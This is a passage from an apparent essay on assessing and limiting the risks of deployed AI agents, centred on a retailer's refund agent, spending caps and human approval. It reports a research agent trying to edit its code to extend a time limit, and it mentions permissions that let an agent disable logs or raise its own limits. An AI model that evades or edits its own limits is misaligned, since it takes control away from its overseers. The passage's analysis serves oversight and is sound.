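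The firm can still describe how severe such a harm would be. Reid and colleagues suggest asking how many people it could reach, how fast it would develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it could set off further harm. Revealing a person's address may affect only that person, but the harm is immediate, can't be undone, and could lead to violence.

For harms like these, prohibiting an action is often better than calculating its expected harm, especially when the agent can do its job without the permission. Suppose 50 refund requests a day require someone to look up an address, and passing each one to staff costs $4. Removing the agent's access to addresses would then cost $200 a day, and the firm can decide whether the protection is worth that without estimating how often the agent would reveal an address. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar approach in international law,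 which bans chemical and biological weapons outright instead of managing their risks.

The argument is even stronger for permissions that could lead to a loss of control, such as those that let the agent raise its own spending limit, create new accounts or switch off its logs. The firm has no data to estimate how often the agent would misuse them, the harm could spread well beyond the firm, and an agent that pays refunds needs none of them.

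But a prohibition can also cause harm. If a hospital barred an agent from reading patients' medication records, the agent couldn't leak them, but it also couldn't warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs. Since either choice could hurt people, the hospital has to compare how often each harm would occur, even if its estimates are rough. The retailer has a simpler version of this problem with payments, which it can't prohibit because making them is the agent's job.

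### One score or several

People could game a single score for each agent, though a manager who has to review 30 agents might reasonably ask for one. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues raised the same worry about benchmarks. The refund team could improve its score by testing the agent on easy requests, or by having it turn down difficult ones, which would pass the cost on to customers. A team could game separate figures too. It helps more to have someone outside the team choose the test requests at random, and to report how often the agent refuses a valid claim.

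The greater danger of a single score is false assurance. An expected loss of $7,300 a day doesn't show that the firm could lose $133,000 in four hours, much as AURA's average could hide a missing backup. The assessment doesn't need to produce a single number, because a manager could take in the expected loss, the loss on a very bad day and a short list of prohibited actions in a minute or two. Supporters of a single score have a fair point that the manager would still have to combine these figures to make one decision, and might do so carelessly.

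A single score also can't serve every purpose. Jackson and colleagues note that setting a risk threshold may call for cautious, upper-limit estimates, while rough ones may be enough to decide what to fix first. The retailer could use the $7,300 to decide whether it can afford to launch the agent, but it would be better off using its best estimate of the error rate to compare two improvements to the agent.

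Cost is a good reason to keep some assessments short. An agent that books meeting rooms may need only a list of its permissions, and measuring all nine quantities could cost more than the agent would ever lose. For the refund agent, 108 hours of staff time costs little compared with a possible loss of $7,300 a day. Reducing the results to one score would save very little, because an accurate score requires the same measurements.

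### Limits before estimates

The retailer could skip most of the measurement and restrict what the agent can do. Reid and colleagues favour controlling an agent's actions over trying to perfect its reasoning, and compare this to companies requiring approval for large expenditures. The case for this is strong because the firm can set its $20,000 cap without knowing the agent's error rate, and the cap will also stop unforeseen faults, as long as they raise the total.

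Setting a limit still requires knowing how much the daily total normally varies and how much a fault could lose. If the total normally varies by several thousand dollars, a $5,000 cap would keep stopping the agent on ordinary days, while a $100,000 cap would prevent only a quarter of the loss from the four-hour fault. An agent can also lose a lot of money without reaching a limit, as the refund agent might through its ordinary mistakes.

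An agent may also try to get around a limit. Reid and colleagues cite The AI Scientist, a research agent that in some cases ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. The retailer should therefore put its cap in the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

Requiring a person to approve every refund would not solve the problem either. At ten seconds each, 10,000 approvals a day would take almost 28 hours of work, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Approval is more useful for a small number of unusual or very large refunds.

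The best time to set limits is before launch, when the firm knows least about the agent. The firm can then decide which limits to relax based on what it measures after launch. For example, if the audit of 1,300 refunds found no errors, the firm might let the agent pay somewhat larger refunds without approval. That result wouldn't justify giving the agent access to customers' addresses, because the audit didn't test how well the agent keeps them private.
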